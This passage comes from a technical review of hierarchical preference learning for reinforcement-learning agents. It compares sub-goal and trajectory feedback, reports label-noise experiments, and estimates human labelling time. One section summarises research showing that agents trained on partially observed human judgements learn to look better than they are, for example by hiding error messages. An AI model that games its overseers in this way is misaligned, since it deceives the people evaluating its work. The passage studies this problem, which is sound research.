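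*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) generalizes this point. Imagine each option as a dot, with a line between any two options that people have compared. The better the lines connect the dots, the smaller the guaranteed limit on the error in the scores. If the dots fall into two groups with no line between them, as they do when the robot asks only about driving style, the guarantee no longer holds.

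They found signs of this in real data. They trained four scoring models, each on a different collection of comparisons between answers written by chatbots or people, and tested them all on the same questions. Two safety-focused collections were poorly connected to the test questions, and the models trained on them ranked 74% and 75% of the answer pairs correctly. The model trained on a better-connected collection ranked 78% correctly, even though it separated good answers from bad ones by a smaller margin.

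HhP has the same problem one level up. It compares sub-goals only from the same state, so its labels don't determine how scores in one state should relate to scores in another, no matter how many comparisons it collects. Suppose the preference model scores the two best sub-goals 0.9 and 0.7 in the first room of Door Key, but 0.3 and 0.1 in the second. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 in the second room would fit the labels equally well. But HhP gives the agent these scores as a bonus. With the lower scores, the bonus for the best sub-goal in the first room would be three times the bonus for the best one in the second, so the agent might be slow to leave the first room.

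### Plans as they are and plans as they should be

When the program does ask about high-level plans, the person needs some idea of how well the agent will carry them out. Yan and Lipton consider two versions of the question, in which the person judges the plan either as the agent would carry it out now or as if the agent carried out every step perfectly.

Suppose a robot can reach a room by a narrow ledge or by a long corridor, and it still falls off the ledge half the time. A person who judges the sub-goals by how the robot currently executes them picks the corridor, while one who assumes perfect execution picks the ledge. Judging by current execution is harder, because the person has to know how good the robot is at each sub-goal and update that estimate as it improves. Yan and Lipton suggest that an AI system might supply this information.

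Imagining perfect execution is easier but introduces a bias, because the program matches labels about trips the agent cannot yet make to the trips it does make. Collecting more high-level labels doesn't remove this bias, since it affects every label. The bias shrinks only as the low-level policies improve.

Yan and Lipton's method, Hier-REGIME, applies REGIME at both levels. It collects comparisons of low-level trips, learns a reward from them and works out a policy for each sub-goal. It then freezes those policies and collects comparisons of high-level plans. If Nl is the number of low-level labels and Nh the number of high-level labels, the gap between the learned plan and the best one shrinks at these rates:

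| High-level question | Guaranteed error, up to constants | Low-level labels needed to halve the low-level term |
|---|---|---|
| As carried out now | Nl^(−1/2) + Nh^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| As if carried out perfectly | Nl^(−1/4) + Nh^(−1/2) | 16 times as many |
| None, where low-level labels suffice | Nl^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |

Ignoring constants, when people judge current execution, reducing the low-level term to 0.1 takes 100 low-level labels, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 400. When people imagine perfect execution, the same reductions take 10,000 and 160,000 labels. In both cases, halving the high-level term takes four times as many high-level labels.

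These rates are upper bounds on the error, so 16 times as many labels are enough, but a better method might need fewer. The rates also don't account for the effort each question takes, so the easier question might still take less of people's time overall.

HhP's question is closer to the one about perfect execution, because the person sees a picture of the agent already at the key, with no sign of how often it fails to get there. But in HhP the person compares two possible next sub-goals rather than two complete plans. HhP also trains its low-level policies without labels, so a large Nl would mean a lot of practice for the agent rather than a lot of human work.

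### When low-level questions are enough

Yan and Lipton also find that a program should skip high-level questions whenever low-level ones suffice. Low-level questions suffice when everything that distinguishes one plan from another also varies between the low-level trips.

Suppose Ana cares only about how long the robot takes and how often it bumps into things, not which room it visits. Trips to the kitchen differ in both respects. By comparing enough of them, she reveals how many extra seconds she would accept to avoid a bump. The program can then calculate the value of any plan, so it doesn't have to ask her whether the robot should visit the kitchen or the workshop first.

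This finding favours trajectory comparisons in tasks where people care mainly about how the agent moves, while sub-goal comparisons have the advantage where they care mainly about where it goes.

### What it costs to judge only the outcome

A related issue arises in research on mathematical reasoning, where a person can mark each step of a solution (*process supervision*) or judge only the whole (*outcome supervision*). Marking every step takes a lot of work, so theorists have asked whether it is necessary.

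Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. This factor can still be large. Their result also covers comparisons between whole trajectories, and in that bound the number of labels grows with the cube of the length, so a task of 1,000 steps could take 8,000 times as many labels as one of 50, other things being equal. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) narrows the gap for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts, where judging only outcomes adds one factor of the task's length. If this means 1,000 times as many attempts for a task of 1,000 steps, the two methods need about the same number of labels, since process supervision takes 1,000 labels per attempt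 and outcome supervision takes one.

Jia and colleagues' result depends on *coverage*, meaning that the recorded attempts must visit, reasonably often, every situation the trained agent will later face. An untrained agent in Door Key hardly ever gets past the door, so its early attempts contain almost no information about the second room, and the theorem offers no useful guarantee.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by studying processes in which each step blurs the effects of earlier ones. If 85% of the signal survives each step, 10,000 final results are enough to judge steps up to about 47 steps before the end. If 90% survives, the limit is 72. Doubling the number of results at 85% extends the range by only about four steps. The two theories are consistent, because the amount of data needed for good coverage grows exponentially with length in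 Emadi's processes.

Emadi's remedy is to add checkpoints at which someone judges the work so far. Each checkpoint restores the signal, and if every step degrades it equally, even spacing is best in the worst case. A sub-goal every 50 steps could naturally serve as such a checkpoint. In Door Key, the signal from the key doesn't fade, because an agent that never picks it up never reaches the exit. Sub-goals should help more than in Door Key when an early mistake is hard to detect from the result.

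### The broken vase

Sub-goal comparisons can also miss preferences about how a robot reaches a sub-goal. Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a table. One route takes 12 steps and goes around a vase, while the other takes 8 steps and knocks the vase over. The picture of the sub-goal shows the robot at the table with the vase out of view, so it looks the same for both routes.

Both routes lead to the same picture, so they get the same label. The label carries no information about the vase, and collecting more labels like it would not help. HhP's low-level policy receives +1 for reaching the table by either route, and if it discounts later rewards, it will favor the shorter one. The curiosity bonus may make the problem worse, since a broken vase is unfamiliar.

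A wider picture would not necessarily help, because in HhP the person judges a stored image of the sub-goal, not the state the robot will actually reach. The stored image may show an intact vase even if the robot would break it. In MiniGrid, the current state has to match the sub-goal, so breaking the vase would count as failing to reach it. The Atari test only checks whether enough pixels have changed, so it would probably not detect the broken vase.

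Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when people see only part of an agent's behaviour. If people see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, enough comparisons determine the total value of every trajectory up to a constant, which is all the agent needs to find the best policy. If they see only part, they have to guess the rest. Suppose reaching the table is worth 5 points and breaking a vase on the way loses 10. A person who sees only the final image, which doesn't show the vase, guesses that one trip in ten breaks it. They would value every trip at 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 points, when a trip is actually worth 5 if the vase survives and −5 if it breaks.

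Lang and colleagues prove that training on such judgements can produce agents that look better than they are, or that waste effort making a good impression. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software learns to hide error messages. HhP's low-level policies do not train on people's judgements, so they are not rewarded for impressing people or for keeping the vase intact.

### Asking about the route

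The designer can ban some behaviour along the way, for example by adding a penalty for hitting objects. This takes no labels, but the designer has to think of the vase in advance and give the robot a way to detect it. Learning from preferences was meant to avoid this kind of expert work. A strict ban can also break the reachability assumption. If the vase stands in the only doorway, no permitted route leads to the table.

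Another option is to place sub-goals closer together, so that one of them lies on the careful route. With a sub-goal every 10 steps, the 1,000-step task has 100 high-level choices, and finding the best of ten sub-goals for each choice would take 900 comparisons instead of 180. People would still see only snapshots, and the robot could break something between them.

Collecting a few low-level labels may take less effort. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each trajectory by a list of features that matter to people. They prove that feedback removes all ambiguity if the features people perceive in what they see can be combined to produce those of every possible trajectory. Suppose the features are "reached the table" and "broke the vase", and people assume the vase is intact unless they see otherwise. The end pictures then have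 the values (1, 0) and (0, 0), which cannot be combined to give (1, 1). A single clip of the robot reaching the table and breaking the vase supplies the missing (1, 1). The theorem assumes that the program has an accurate model of what people believe when they look at each picture, which it rarely does in practice.

The program also has to find the right clips to show. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reveal most about the reward, so it favours pairs that differ in ways earlier feedback hasn't settled. If people answer correctly 95% of the time, the majority of three labels on such a pair is right more than 99% of the time. Three labels could therefore be enough to establish that breaking the vase is bad, but it would take more to establish how long a detour is worth taking to avoid it. Someone still has to watch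 the whole trip, and the program must already represent the vase as a feature.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes an older framework, from 2018, in which a trainer checks the agent's sub-goal before its actions. If the sub-goal is wrong, the trainer names a better one and ignores the actions. If the sub-goal is right but an action is wrong, the trainer supplies the correct action. This saves the trainer from correcting actions taken toward the wrong sub-goal, but supplying the correct action takes more skill than choosing between two clips.

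### From the theorems to neural networks

Yan and Lipton assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas HhP's preference model is a neural network that learns its own features from images. The proof that low-level comparisons cannot rank sub-goals still applies, because if the network can represent both of the rewards in the proof, the labels do not determine which one it learns. The network may assign the workshop a high value because it resembles another valuable room, but that value comes from how the network generalises, not from the labels. The vase problem also remains, since no network can recover a difference that is missing from its training data.

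The error rates are much less certain to carry over. They depend on the number of features and on a fairly accurate simulator of the environment, and Yan and Lipton ran no experiments to test them. Their guarantee also compares the agent only with the best plan that uses the given sub-goals. If those sub-goals send the robot on a detour, the agent is compared with the best plan that takes the detour. HhP adds sub-goals during training, so it lacks the fixed goal function that the theorem requires.

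Some of the other results do not require linear rewards. Jia and colleagues allow any finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and Pukdee and colleagues calculated their measure of connectedness for a small neural network. Both assume that training finds the best possible fit to the labels and that the comparisons are independent samples. Training a large network may not find the best fit, and HhP's comparisons are not independent because it chooses each question based on what it has already learned.

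People's choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial labels. When the labels fitted the formula, increasing their number from 128 to about 131,000 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the labels did not fit, the same increase reduced the error only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and some error would remain with any amount of data.

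Door Key shows another gap between the theory and HhP. Hier-REGIME plans with a simulator, which it can use to determine that a locked door needs a key, so it needs labels only to learn what people value. HhP has no simulator. When a person tells it to fetch the key first, the label mainly conveys how the world works, since nobody values the key for its own sake. Yan and Lipton's rates describe how many labels it takes to learn what people want, but they do not predict how many it takes to learn how the world works.

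## Simulation experiments with artificial or altered labels

In a simulation, researchers can change one thing about the labels, such as the share of wrong answers, and keep everything else the same. If the agent's average score then falls by more than chance would explain, the change caused the fall. These experiments can show how many labels an agent needs and how accurate the labels must be. They cannot measure human effort, such as the practice people need or the trouble they have with confusing pictures, because a program answers the questions.

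Bougie and Ichise ran several simulation experiments on HhP with artificial or altered labels. Zhou and colleagues later compared HhP with their own method, MENTOR, using mostly artificial labels, and HhP did much worse.

### Wrong answers and poor sub-goals

In most of HhP's experiments, three people answered the questions. To imitate less reliable labellers, Bougie and Ichise gave the agent a wrong answer with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. In a separate test, they used sub-goals found at random instead of those found by HhP's discovery method.

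Four of the six tasks were Atari games: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye (a detective drives around catching thieves), Gravitar (a spacecraft destroys bunkers while gravity pulls it down) and Pitfall (a treasure hunt among pits and quicksand). In KeyCorridor, a MiniGrid task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In the sixth task, a simulated robot arm moves a box to a target in the air. The table gives the average and standard deviation of ten runs.

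| Task | Normal | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Random sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,914 ± 979 | 18,657 ± 1,168 | 16,569 ± 1,453 | 15,028 ± 1,625 | 12,698 ± 2,865 |
| Private Eye | 68,874 ± 8,265 | 66,145 ± 1,609 | 63,693 ± 2,272 | 58,304 ± 2,263 | 49,217 ± 6,580 |
| Gravitar | 3,100 ± 714 | 2,941 ± 963 | 2,836 ± 1,231 | 2,564 ± 1,456 | 2,547 ± 687 |
| Pitfall | 1,288 ± 169 | 992 ± 205 | 759 ± 301 | 704 ± 416 | 576 ± 220 |
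| KeyCorridor | 91% ± 2 | 90% ± 4 | 84% ± 7 | 77% ± 12 | 65% ± 11 |
| Robot arm | 97% ± 3 | 94% ± 4 | 79% ± 7 | 76% ± 9 | 39% ± 14 |

(The paper prints the normal spread for Private Eye as 1,265 beside these results and as 8,265 everywhere else.)

With 20% of the answers wrong, the average fell by 15% in Private Eye and KeyCorridor, by 45% in Pitfall, and by amounts between these in the other tasks. Random sub-goals lowered the average further in all six tasks, but the evidence for this is stronger in some tasks than in others. In the robot task, the gap between random sub-goals and 20% wrong answers is about seven times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages. The gap is about four standard errors in Private Eye and a little over two in Montezuma's Revenge and KeyCorridor, which chance could produce occasionally. It is less than one in Pitfall,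 and the two averages are practically the same in Gravitar.

The ranking of sub-goals and answers depends on how much damage each test does, so these results do not show that good sub-goals matter more than good answers. Random sub-goals are about as bad as sub-goals can get without sabotage, whereas labels that are 20% wrong are still mostly right. The equivalent test for answers would use coin flips, which make 50% of the labels wrong, but Bougie and Ichise did not test this. As a rough extrapolation, if the score in Montezuma's Revenge kept falling at the same rate, coin flips would lower it by about 12,000 points, compared with 7,200 for random sub-goals.

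The harm done by 20% wrong answers is also a little surprising. HhP's formula already allows for more than a quarter of answers being wrong, so if people compared the same two sub-goals many times in the same state, flipping a fifth of their answers would barely change the best-fitting scores. The damage probably comes from choices the agent asks about only once or twice. A single label is wrong 20% of the time, while the majority of three is wrong about 10%. An agent that spreads 3,000 questions over a whole Atari game rarely gets three answers about the same choice.

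The errors in this test are random, so they partly cancel out. Real mistakes are likely to be worse in this respect, because a person who misunderstands a game gives the same wrong answer every time, and more labels from that person only reinforce it. HhP's separate trial with a non-expert labeller comes closer to this situation.

### Where good sub-goals come from

The natural alternative to random sub-goals is a list written by an expert. Bougie and Ichise considered this infeasible for whole Atari games, so their scores do not show whether an expert's list would have outperformed the sub-goals HhP discovered.

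A navigation experiment without human labels suggests that even a sensible list of sub-goals can hold an agent back. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), the agent either found its own sub-goals or used a hand-made list containing each doorway and the final goal. Doorways are what most people would choose in a building. With the hand-made list, the agent took about twice as long to settle on a policy, and its route was about ten steps longer. The paper's explanation is that the fixed list restricted exploration, since this type of agent explores mostly by trying different sub-goals.

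Among reasonable ways of dividing a task, the choice may matter less. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) applies preference learning to language-model agents that do household chores in a text-based simulator. It compares four rules for dividing a chore into parts: two fixed rules, one based on the model's uncertainty and one based on meaning. On familiar types of chore, the success rates were 68% and 69% with the fixed rules, 73% with the uncertainty rule and 71% with the meaning rule, compared with 64% for the strongest rival method. The largest difference between the four rules was seven chores out of 140, which could be chance.

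### A labeller that learns from the agent

Bougie and Ichise also replaced people entirely with a *scripted labeller*, a program that answers the comparison questions. Their labeller is a neural network that learns from the agent's own attempts to estimate how many points usually follow when the agent pursues a given sub-goal from a given state. It answers each question by picking whichever of the two sub-goals has the higher estimate. The results are again averages over ten runs.

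| Game | People | Scripted labeller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,914 ± 979 | 13,125 ± 1,612 | −34% |
| Private Eye | 68,874 ± 8,265 | 46,601 ± 6,459 | −32% |
| Pitfall | 1,288 ± 169 | 611 ± 154 | −53% |
| Seaquest | 17,143 ± 1,231 | 14,286 ± 1,029 | −17% |
| Gravitar | 3,100 ± 714 | 2,947 ± 830 | −5% |
| Solaris | 3,996 ± 511 | 3,804 ± 524 | −5% |

The researchers describe the two as similar in most games, with Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall as the exceptions, but their results show a larger advantage for people. The gap is more than six times its standard error in Private Eye and more than five times in Seaquest, so people were clearly better in four of the six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, people's answers were more useful even after the researchers made a fifth of them wrong.

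This scripted labeller's only source of information is the agent's experience. Until the agent has picked up a key and scored, no data would lead the network to rate the key highly, and the agent's high-level policy already learns from the same points. A person can recommend the key on the first day of training, so the gap between the two columns roughly measures how much people's background knowledge adds. The gap is large in games where points come rarely and after long sequences of actions, and small in Gravitar and Solaris.

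Human advice may help little in Gravitar, where a one-level agent with the same kind of curiosity bonus and no labels scored 3,906, more than any version of HhP. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same agent scored 8,152, well below even HhP with random sub-goals.

### Removing parts and adding questions

HhP's component test is consistent with this, since preferences raised final scores much more than curiosity did. In Pitfall, the agent with curiosity alone had about 260 points halfway through training, while the full method finished with 1,288.

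Bougie and Ichise then varied how many questions the agent could ask. In the six Atari games, scores generally improved with more questions, but the gain from 3,000 to 6,000 was negligible. In four MiniGrid tasks, fewer than 200 questions were enough. In a large version of Door Key and in a maze with hidden keys and blocked doors, an agent with 50 questions started more slowly than one with 150 or 200 but ended up performing about as well.

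They suggest that 3,000 answers already cover the important sub-goals. The result may also be flat because the agent asks only when its uncertainty exceeds the threshold, so it may stop before using its full budget of questions. In the robot task with the box, it asked an average of 156 questions out of a permitted 750. If something similar happened in the Atari games, doubling the budget would have changed the training very little. In either case, HhP uses fewer labels than its budget allows in some tasks, and raising the budget is not a promising way to improve the agent.

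### MENTOR's limit on distance

The Four Rooms task used by Zhou and colleagues shows why MENTOR limits how far away a sub-goal can be. The agent starts in the bottom right room and has to reach a point in the top right room. A wall separates the two, so the agent must go through both rooms on the left. If people keep choosing sub-goals near the finish, the agent fails to reach any of them early in training, and the high-level policy learns nothing about which nearer sub-goal would have helped.

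MENTOR therefore trains the high-level policy to maximise the average of

p(s, g, G) − α × max(d(s, g) − k, 0)

Here p is the preference model's score for pursuing sub-goal g from state s when the final goal is G. The learned distance from the current state to the sub-goal is d, the current limit is k, and α sets the size of the penalty. A sub-goal within the limit incurs no penalty. For the limit to work, d must start from the agent, as the accompanying text describes, although one printed version of the formula measures it from the sub-goal to the final goal. A small bonus for varied choices keeps the high-level policy exploring.

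Suppose the limit is 0.20 and α is 4. A sub-goal near the finish has a score of 0.9 and a distance of 0.35, so its value after the penalty is 0.9 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.3. A doorway has a score of 0.5 and a distance of 0.15, which is within the limit, so its value stays at 0.5 and the high-level policy learns to choose it. Once the limit has risen to 0.35, the sub-goal near the finish is no longer penalized and has the higher value.

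The limit moves according to a simple rule. After each round of training, the program tests the low-level policy on sub-goals that the high-level policy has chosen:

- if it reaches at least 60% of them, k rises by 0.05;
- if it reaches fewer than 30%, k falls by 0.05;
- otherwise, k stays the same.

The penalty weight, α, also adjusts automatically, growing when the chosen sub-goals lie beyond the limit and shrinking towards zero when they lie within it. Fixed weights worked less well in the box-lifting task. With a weight of 0.5 or 5, the agent was slow to stay within the limit, and with 20 it learned faster but less stably.

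MENTOR trains a network to predict how many steps apart two states are, because straight-line distance would be misleading in Four Rooms, where the goal is close to the start but on the other side of a wall. If the agent passes through one state at step 10 and another at step 35, the target for that pair is 25. The network would have no such data for a sub-goal the agent has never reached, and might wrongly predict that it is close. When a trip of 100 steps ends without reaching its sub-goal, MENTOR therefore trains the network to predict that the sub-goal is 100 steps away. The published limit starts at 0.05, which implies that the program rescales these step counts, and anyone rebuilding MENTOR would need to know how.

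*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) also steers the agent away from sub-goals it cannot reach, but without human labels or a moving limit. When the agent fails to reach a sub-goal, the high-level policy gets zero reward for that choice and loses any reward it could have received afterwards, so it learns to avoid unreliable sub-goals. However, the agent can become too cautious and stop exploring areas where it has failed. MENTOR is less prone to this because its limit widens again as the agent succeeds at nearer sub-goals.

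MENTOR's comparisons also differ slightly from HhP's. The two options can come from different moments, so a person might compare "go to the left doorway from the start" with "go to the finish from the top left room". Such comparisons can connect the scores in different states, which HhP's cannot, but the person has to keep two situations in mind at once.

### Hindsight relabelling

MENTOR trains its low-level policies using *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose the robot arm tries to push a block to point A, but the block ends up at point B. The attempt earns no reward, but it still shows how to push a block to B. The program stores a copy of the record with B as the target and changes the reward from 0 to 1. MENTOR rewrites the targets of about 80% of its low-level training examples in this way.

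An agent that almost never hits its target can thus learn from nearly every attempt, without human labels. Used alone, the technique is a well-known method called hindsight experience replay (HER), which is a baseline in the experiments below. It does not help an agent find places it has never been, so MENTOR combines it with a curiosity bonus for one of its two low-level policies.

### How MENTOR performed

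Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on six tasks with five random seeds (separate runs with different random starting conditions). Four tasks use a simulated robot arm: pushing a block to a target (FetchPush), lifting a block to a target, sliding a drawer, and pushing a block past an obstacle. The other two are Pusher, in which a different arm pushes a puck, and Four Rooms.

A script supplied almost all the labels. In the five robot tasks, it picked whichever option brought the object closer to its target in straight-line distance. That rule would fail in Four Rooms, so the researchers wrote a scoring function that leads through the rooms in the correct order, which means the script for that task contains the solution to the maze. A person looking at a map could supply the same information, but the experiment does not show how quickly or reliably.

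MENTOR learned faster and more consistently than every method it was compared with. These included PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons of trajectories and rarely made progress on these tasks, though it worked on simpler ones. This is one of the few experiments that directly compare learning from sub-goal preferences with learning from trajectory preferences, but it is a poor test of which kind of preference works better. PEBBLE also has only one level and lacks MENTOR's other aids, and any of these differences could have contributed to its failure.

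Removing parts of MENTOR gives cleaner evidence. In FetchPush and the box-lifting task, the agent learned more slowly and less stably when either the preference labels or the distance limit was removed. When Zhou and colleagues merged the two low-level policies into one, the success rate was still lower at the end of training.

They also measured how many episodes the agent needed before it succeeded every time:

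| Labels | Episodes needed | Approximate total labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,522 ± 1,441 | 0 |
| 10 every 100 episodes | 1,820 ± 261 | 180 |
| 10 every 25 episodes | 1,565 ± 128 | 630 |
| 50 every 25 episodes | 1,406 ± 55 | 2,800 |

The first 180 labels saved about 1,700 episodes, and the next 2,600 saved only about 400 more. As in HhP's budget test, most of the benefit comes from a small number of labels. Whether the extra labels are worth collecting depends on how hard a label is to collect compared with running an episode. Saving 400 episodes may matter a lot on a physical robot that breaks things, but it matters little in a simulator, where episodes are easy to run.

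People supplied the labels in only one experiment, on Four Rooms, with ten labels every 25 episodes. The agent learned about as fast as it did with scripted labels, even though the human answers differed from the script's in 10% to 20% of cases, an error rate close to those in HhP's noise test. This is encouraging, but it was a single run, and the runs without labels varied so much that the result could have been luck.

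MENTOR's extra networks also increase computing time, by 76% according to Zhou and colleagues, although the times they list (18.63 minutes against 10.76) give an increase of 73%. The extra time is modest if it saves a person an afternoon of labelling.

### A rival's re-run of HhP

In the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues found it hard to make HhP converge on a stable policy, so they added hindsight relabelling to speed up its learning. Even then, HhP did worse on FetchPush than HER, which uses no human labels. They also saw no clear benefit from it in Pusher or Four Rooms.

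By contrast, Bougie and Ichise had reported that HhP's policies were as good as or better than those of several other methods, among them HER, on four robot-arm tasks, including a version of FetchPush. HhP also learned faster in the box-lifting task.

The set-ups differ in ways that could explain part of the conflict. The original agent received small greyscale images of the scene, while the agents in the re-run received 25 numbers describing the block and the gripper. Exact positions make FetchPush easier for any method, so advice about sub-goals probably helps less. The original HhP also trains a separate low-level policy for each sub-goal. Hindsight relabelling works best with a single policy that takes the target as an input, because a network trained only to reach A learns nothing from an accidental push to B. Adding it may have required rebuilding a large part of HhP.

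The labels also differed, because the re-run used a scripted labeller in the robot tasks. HhP's own tests show that people's answers can be much more useful than a script's. A rule that always favours having the block closer to its target cannot provide guidance that a person might, such as moving the gripper behind the block before pushing. But MENTOR succeeded with the same kind of labels, so they cannot fully explain HhP's poor result.

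Researchers who introduce a new method also have a conflict of interest, because they have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune a competitor's. HhP's results depend on a query threshold, a similarity threshold and several weights, and the published query thresholds do not fit the published formula, so even a conscientious team could have configured it badly. The original paper may have the same bias, since Bougie and Ichise tuned HhP by searching over many settings and compared it with other people's methods.

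The re-run still deserves considerable weight, since it appears to be the only one by another group. It shows at least that HhP is difficult to reproduce from its published description, and that a team with experience in the field could not get a reliable benefit from it on three of six tasks. It also fits a plausible account in which sub-goal labels help most when the order of sub-goals matters. In FetchPush, the hard part is learning to control the block, and there is little to decide about the order. In Montezuma's Revenge, the order matters a lot, and HhP scored more than twice as much there as the one-level agent with a curiosity bonus and no labels. Zhou and colleagues did not run HhP on any Atari game or on MiniGrid, so those results have been neither confirmed nor contradicted.

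## Human time and skill: sub-goal labels against trajectory labels

Bougie and Ichise measured how long people took to answer HhP's questions and tested how much they needed to know to answer them. Judging by their figures, answering these questions seems to take moderately less time than comparing trajectories. However, HhP differs from the earlier methods they compared it with in much more than the question people answer.

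### Who answered, and how quickly

Three people supplied most of HhP's human labels. Bougie and Ichise recruited them from friends and colleagues, and none had special expertise in the tasks. Each spent an hour trying out a task before labelling it. The researchers assigned tasks at random and did not let the labellers talk to each other. Labellers had five seconds to answer each question and took 1.6 seconds on average.

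It made little difference which of the three answered. With one, two or three of them taking part, average scores ranged from 19,321 to 20,005 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 65,256 to 68,874 in Private Eye.

The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate for people labelling similar clips at 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. A person who takes 1.6 seconds per sub-goal question could answer 2,250 in an hour.

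These times come from different people doing different tasks, and several things besides the type of question could explain the gap. HhP's labellers had practised for an hour, while the contractors had read only one or two sentences about the task. HhP's five-second limit also ruled out slow answers, while a contractor who averaged 5 seconds must have taken longer on some questions. A clip lasts one or two seconds, so the contractors spent part of their time watching. Ten sub-goals form only 45 pairs, so HhP's labellers probably saw the same pictures repeatedly, while most clips were new to the contractors.

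Using still images instead of clips probably explains little of the gap in labelling time. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single states, though judging a state is a different task from choosing a sub-goal. Sub-goal questions may well be quicker to answer, but measuring by how much would require a trial in which the same people answer both kinds of question with equal practice and the same time limit.

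### A four- to sixfold saving

Bougie and Ichise also report that HhP needed about half as many labels as agents that learn from clips. This matches the label counts for Atari games, where HhP was limited to 3,000 questions, while Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels (1.8 times as many) and Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 (2.3 times as many).

Multiplying the two savings gives a rough estimate of the total:

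- with clip answers of 3 seconds, (3 / 1.6) × 2 ≈ 3.8
- with clip answers of 5 seconds, (5 / 1.6) × 2 ≈ 6.3

So people spent roughly a sixth to a quarter as much time answering, which is a useful saving. The paper describes a reduction of "several orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold, but it applies the phrase only to the number of labels, and its own estimate there is a factor of two. Christiano and colleagues had already used clips to achieve a reduction of about three orders of magnitude relative to judging everything the agent does.

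HhP's 3,000 answers at 1.6 seconds each take 80 minutes. The longest experiments of Christiano and colleagues took about five hours of human time, nearly four times as long. Adding HhP's hour of practice brings its total to 140 minutes and reduces the saving to about twofold. The practice matters less for someone who labels many runs of the same game, because they only have to practise once.

On short tasks, preparation takes up most of the time. HhP asked an average of 156 questions to learn to lift a box with a robot arm, which is about four minutes of answering after an hour of preparation. In MiniGrid, 50 to 200 questions take one to five minutes. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each of their simulated robots, or 35 to 58 minutes at 3 to 5 seconds each, with almost no preparation. Their robots learned different tasks, so the times aren't directly comparable. But if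 sub-goal labellers need the full hour of preparation, the method may save no time on a single short task.

### A labeller who knew only the controls

Bougie and Ichise tested whether labellers need the practice by training agents with answers from one additional person, whom they call a non-expert. They explained the game's controls to this person but not how the game works. Their "experts" are the three friends and colleagues, so the two groups differ mainly by an hour of practice. The scores are averages over ten runs.

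| Game | Practised labellers | Non-expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,914 ± 979 | 16,125 ± 687 | −19% |
| Private Eye | 68,874 ± 8,265 | 57,090 ± 9,124 | −17% |
| Pitfall | 1,288 ± 169 | 1,022 ± 364 | −21% |
| Seaquest | 17,143 ± 1,231 | 16,062 ± 1,478 | −6% |
| Solaris | 3,996 ± 511 | 3,747 ± 419 | −6% |
| Gravitar | 3,100 ± 714 | 3,081 ± 801 | −1% |

The loss is about ten times its standard error in Montezuma's Revenge, three times in Private Eye and twice in Pitfall. In the other three games, it could be due to chance. An hour of practice therefore seems to help in games where points are rare, but an agent can learn a great deal without it. Only one non-expert took part, so the results don't show how much non-experts differ from one another.

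After training, the researchers gave the non-expert 500 randomly chosen situations from each game. For each one, the non-expert was asked to name the best action and pick the better of two sub-goals, and could skip either question. The table shows how many of the 500 questions the non-expert skipped and how often the remaining answers differed from an expert's.

| Game | Skipped: actions | Skipped: sub-goals | Disagreed: actions | Disagreed: sub-goals |
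|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 118 | 29 | 12% | 5% |
| Private Eye | 132 | 45 | 21% | 7% |
| Pitfall | 147 | 21 | 15% | 8% |
| Seaquest | 61 | 32 | 19% | 11% |
| Solaris | 85 | 30 | 9% | 3% |
| Gravitar | 87 | 12 | 13% | 4% |

The non-expert skipped 21% of the questions about actions but 6% of those about sub-goals. This is good evidence that choosing between two sub-goals takes less knowledge than playing the game.

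The disagreement rates are weaker evidence, because an action question has more possible answers. Two people guessing at random would disagree 50% of the time when choosing between two sub-goals, but 94% of the time when choosing among 18 actions, the full set on an Atari console. The average disagreement was 6% for sub-goals and 15% for actions, which are nearly equal fractions (13% and 16%) of the rates for random guessing.

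The non-expert's mistakes also lowered the agent's score more than random mistakes at the same rate. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 16,125 with labels from a non-expert who disagreed with the expert 5% of the time, and 18,657 when the researchers made 5% of the labels wrong at random. One likely reason is that a person's mistakes don't cancel out as random ones partly do. Another is that the agent requests labels for situations where it is unsure, and a non-expert may find these harder to judge than randomly chosen ones.

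### No clips in the skill test

Naming the best action is a demonstrator's task, so the test doesn't show that sub-goals are easier to compare than clips. Bougie and Ichise still cite it later in their paper to support that conclusion.

In the closest available figure for clips, from Ibarz and colleagues, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning got 5% to 10% of comparisons wrong, judged by the game's own scoring. HhP's non-expert disagreed with an expert on 3% to 11% of sub-goal questions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one measures disagreement with a scoring rule and the other disagreement with a person, but they give no sign that people make many more mistakes with clips than with sub-goals.

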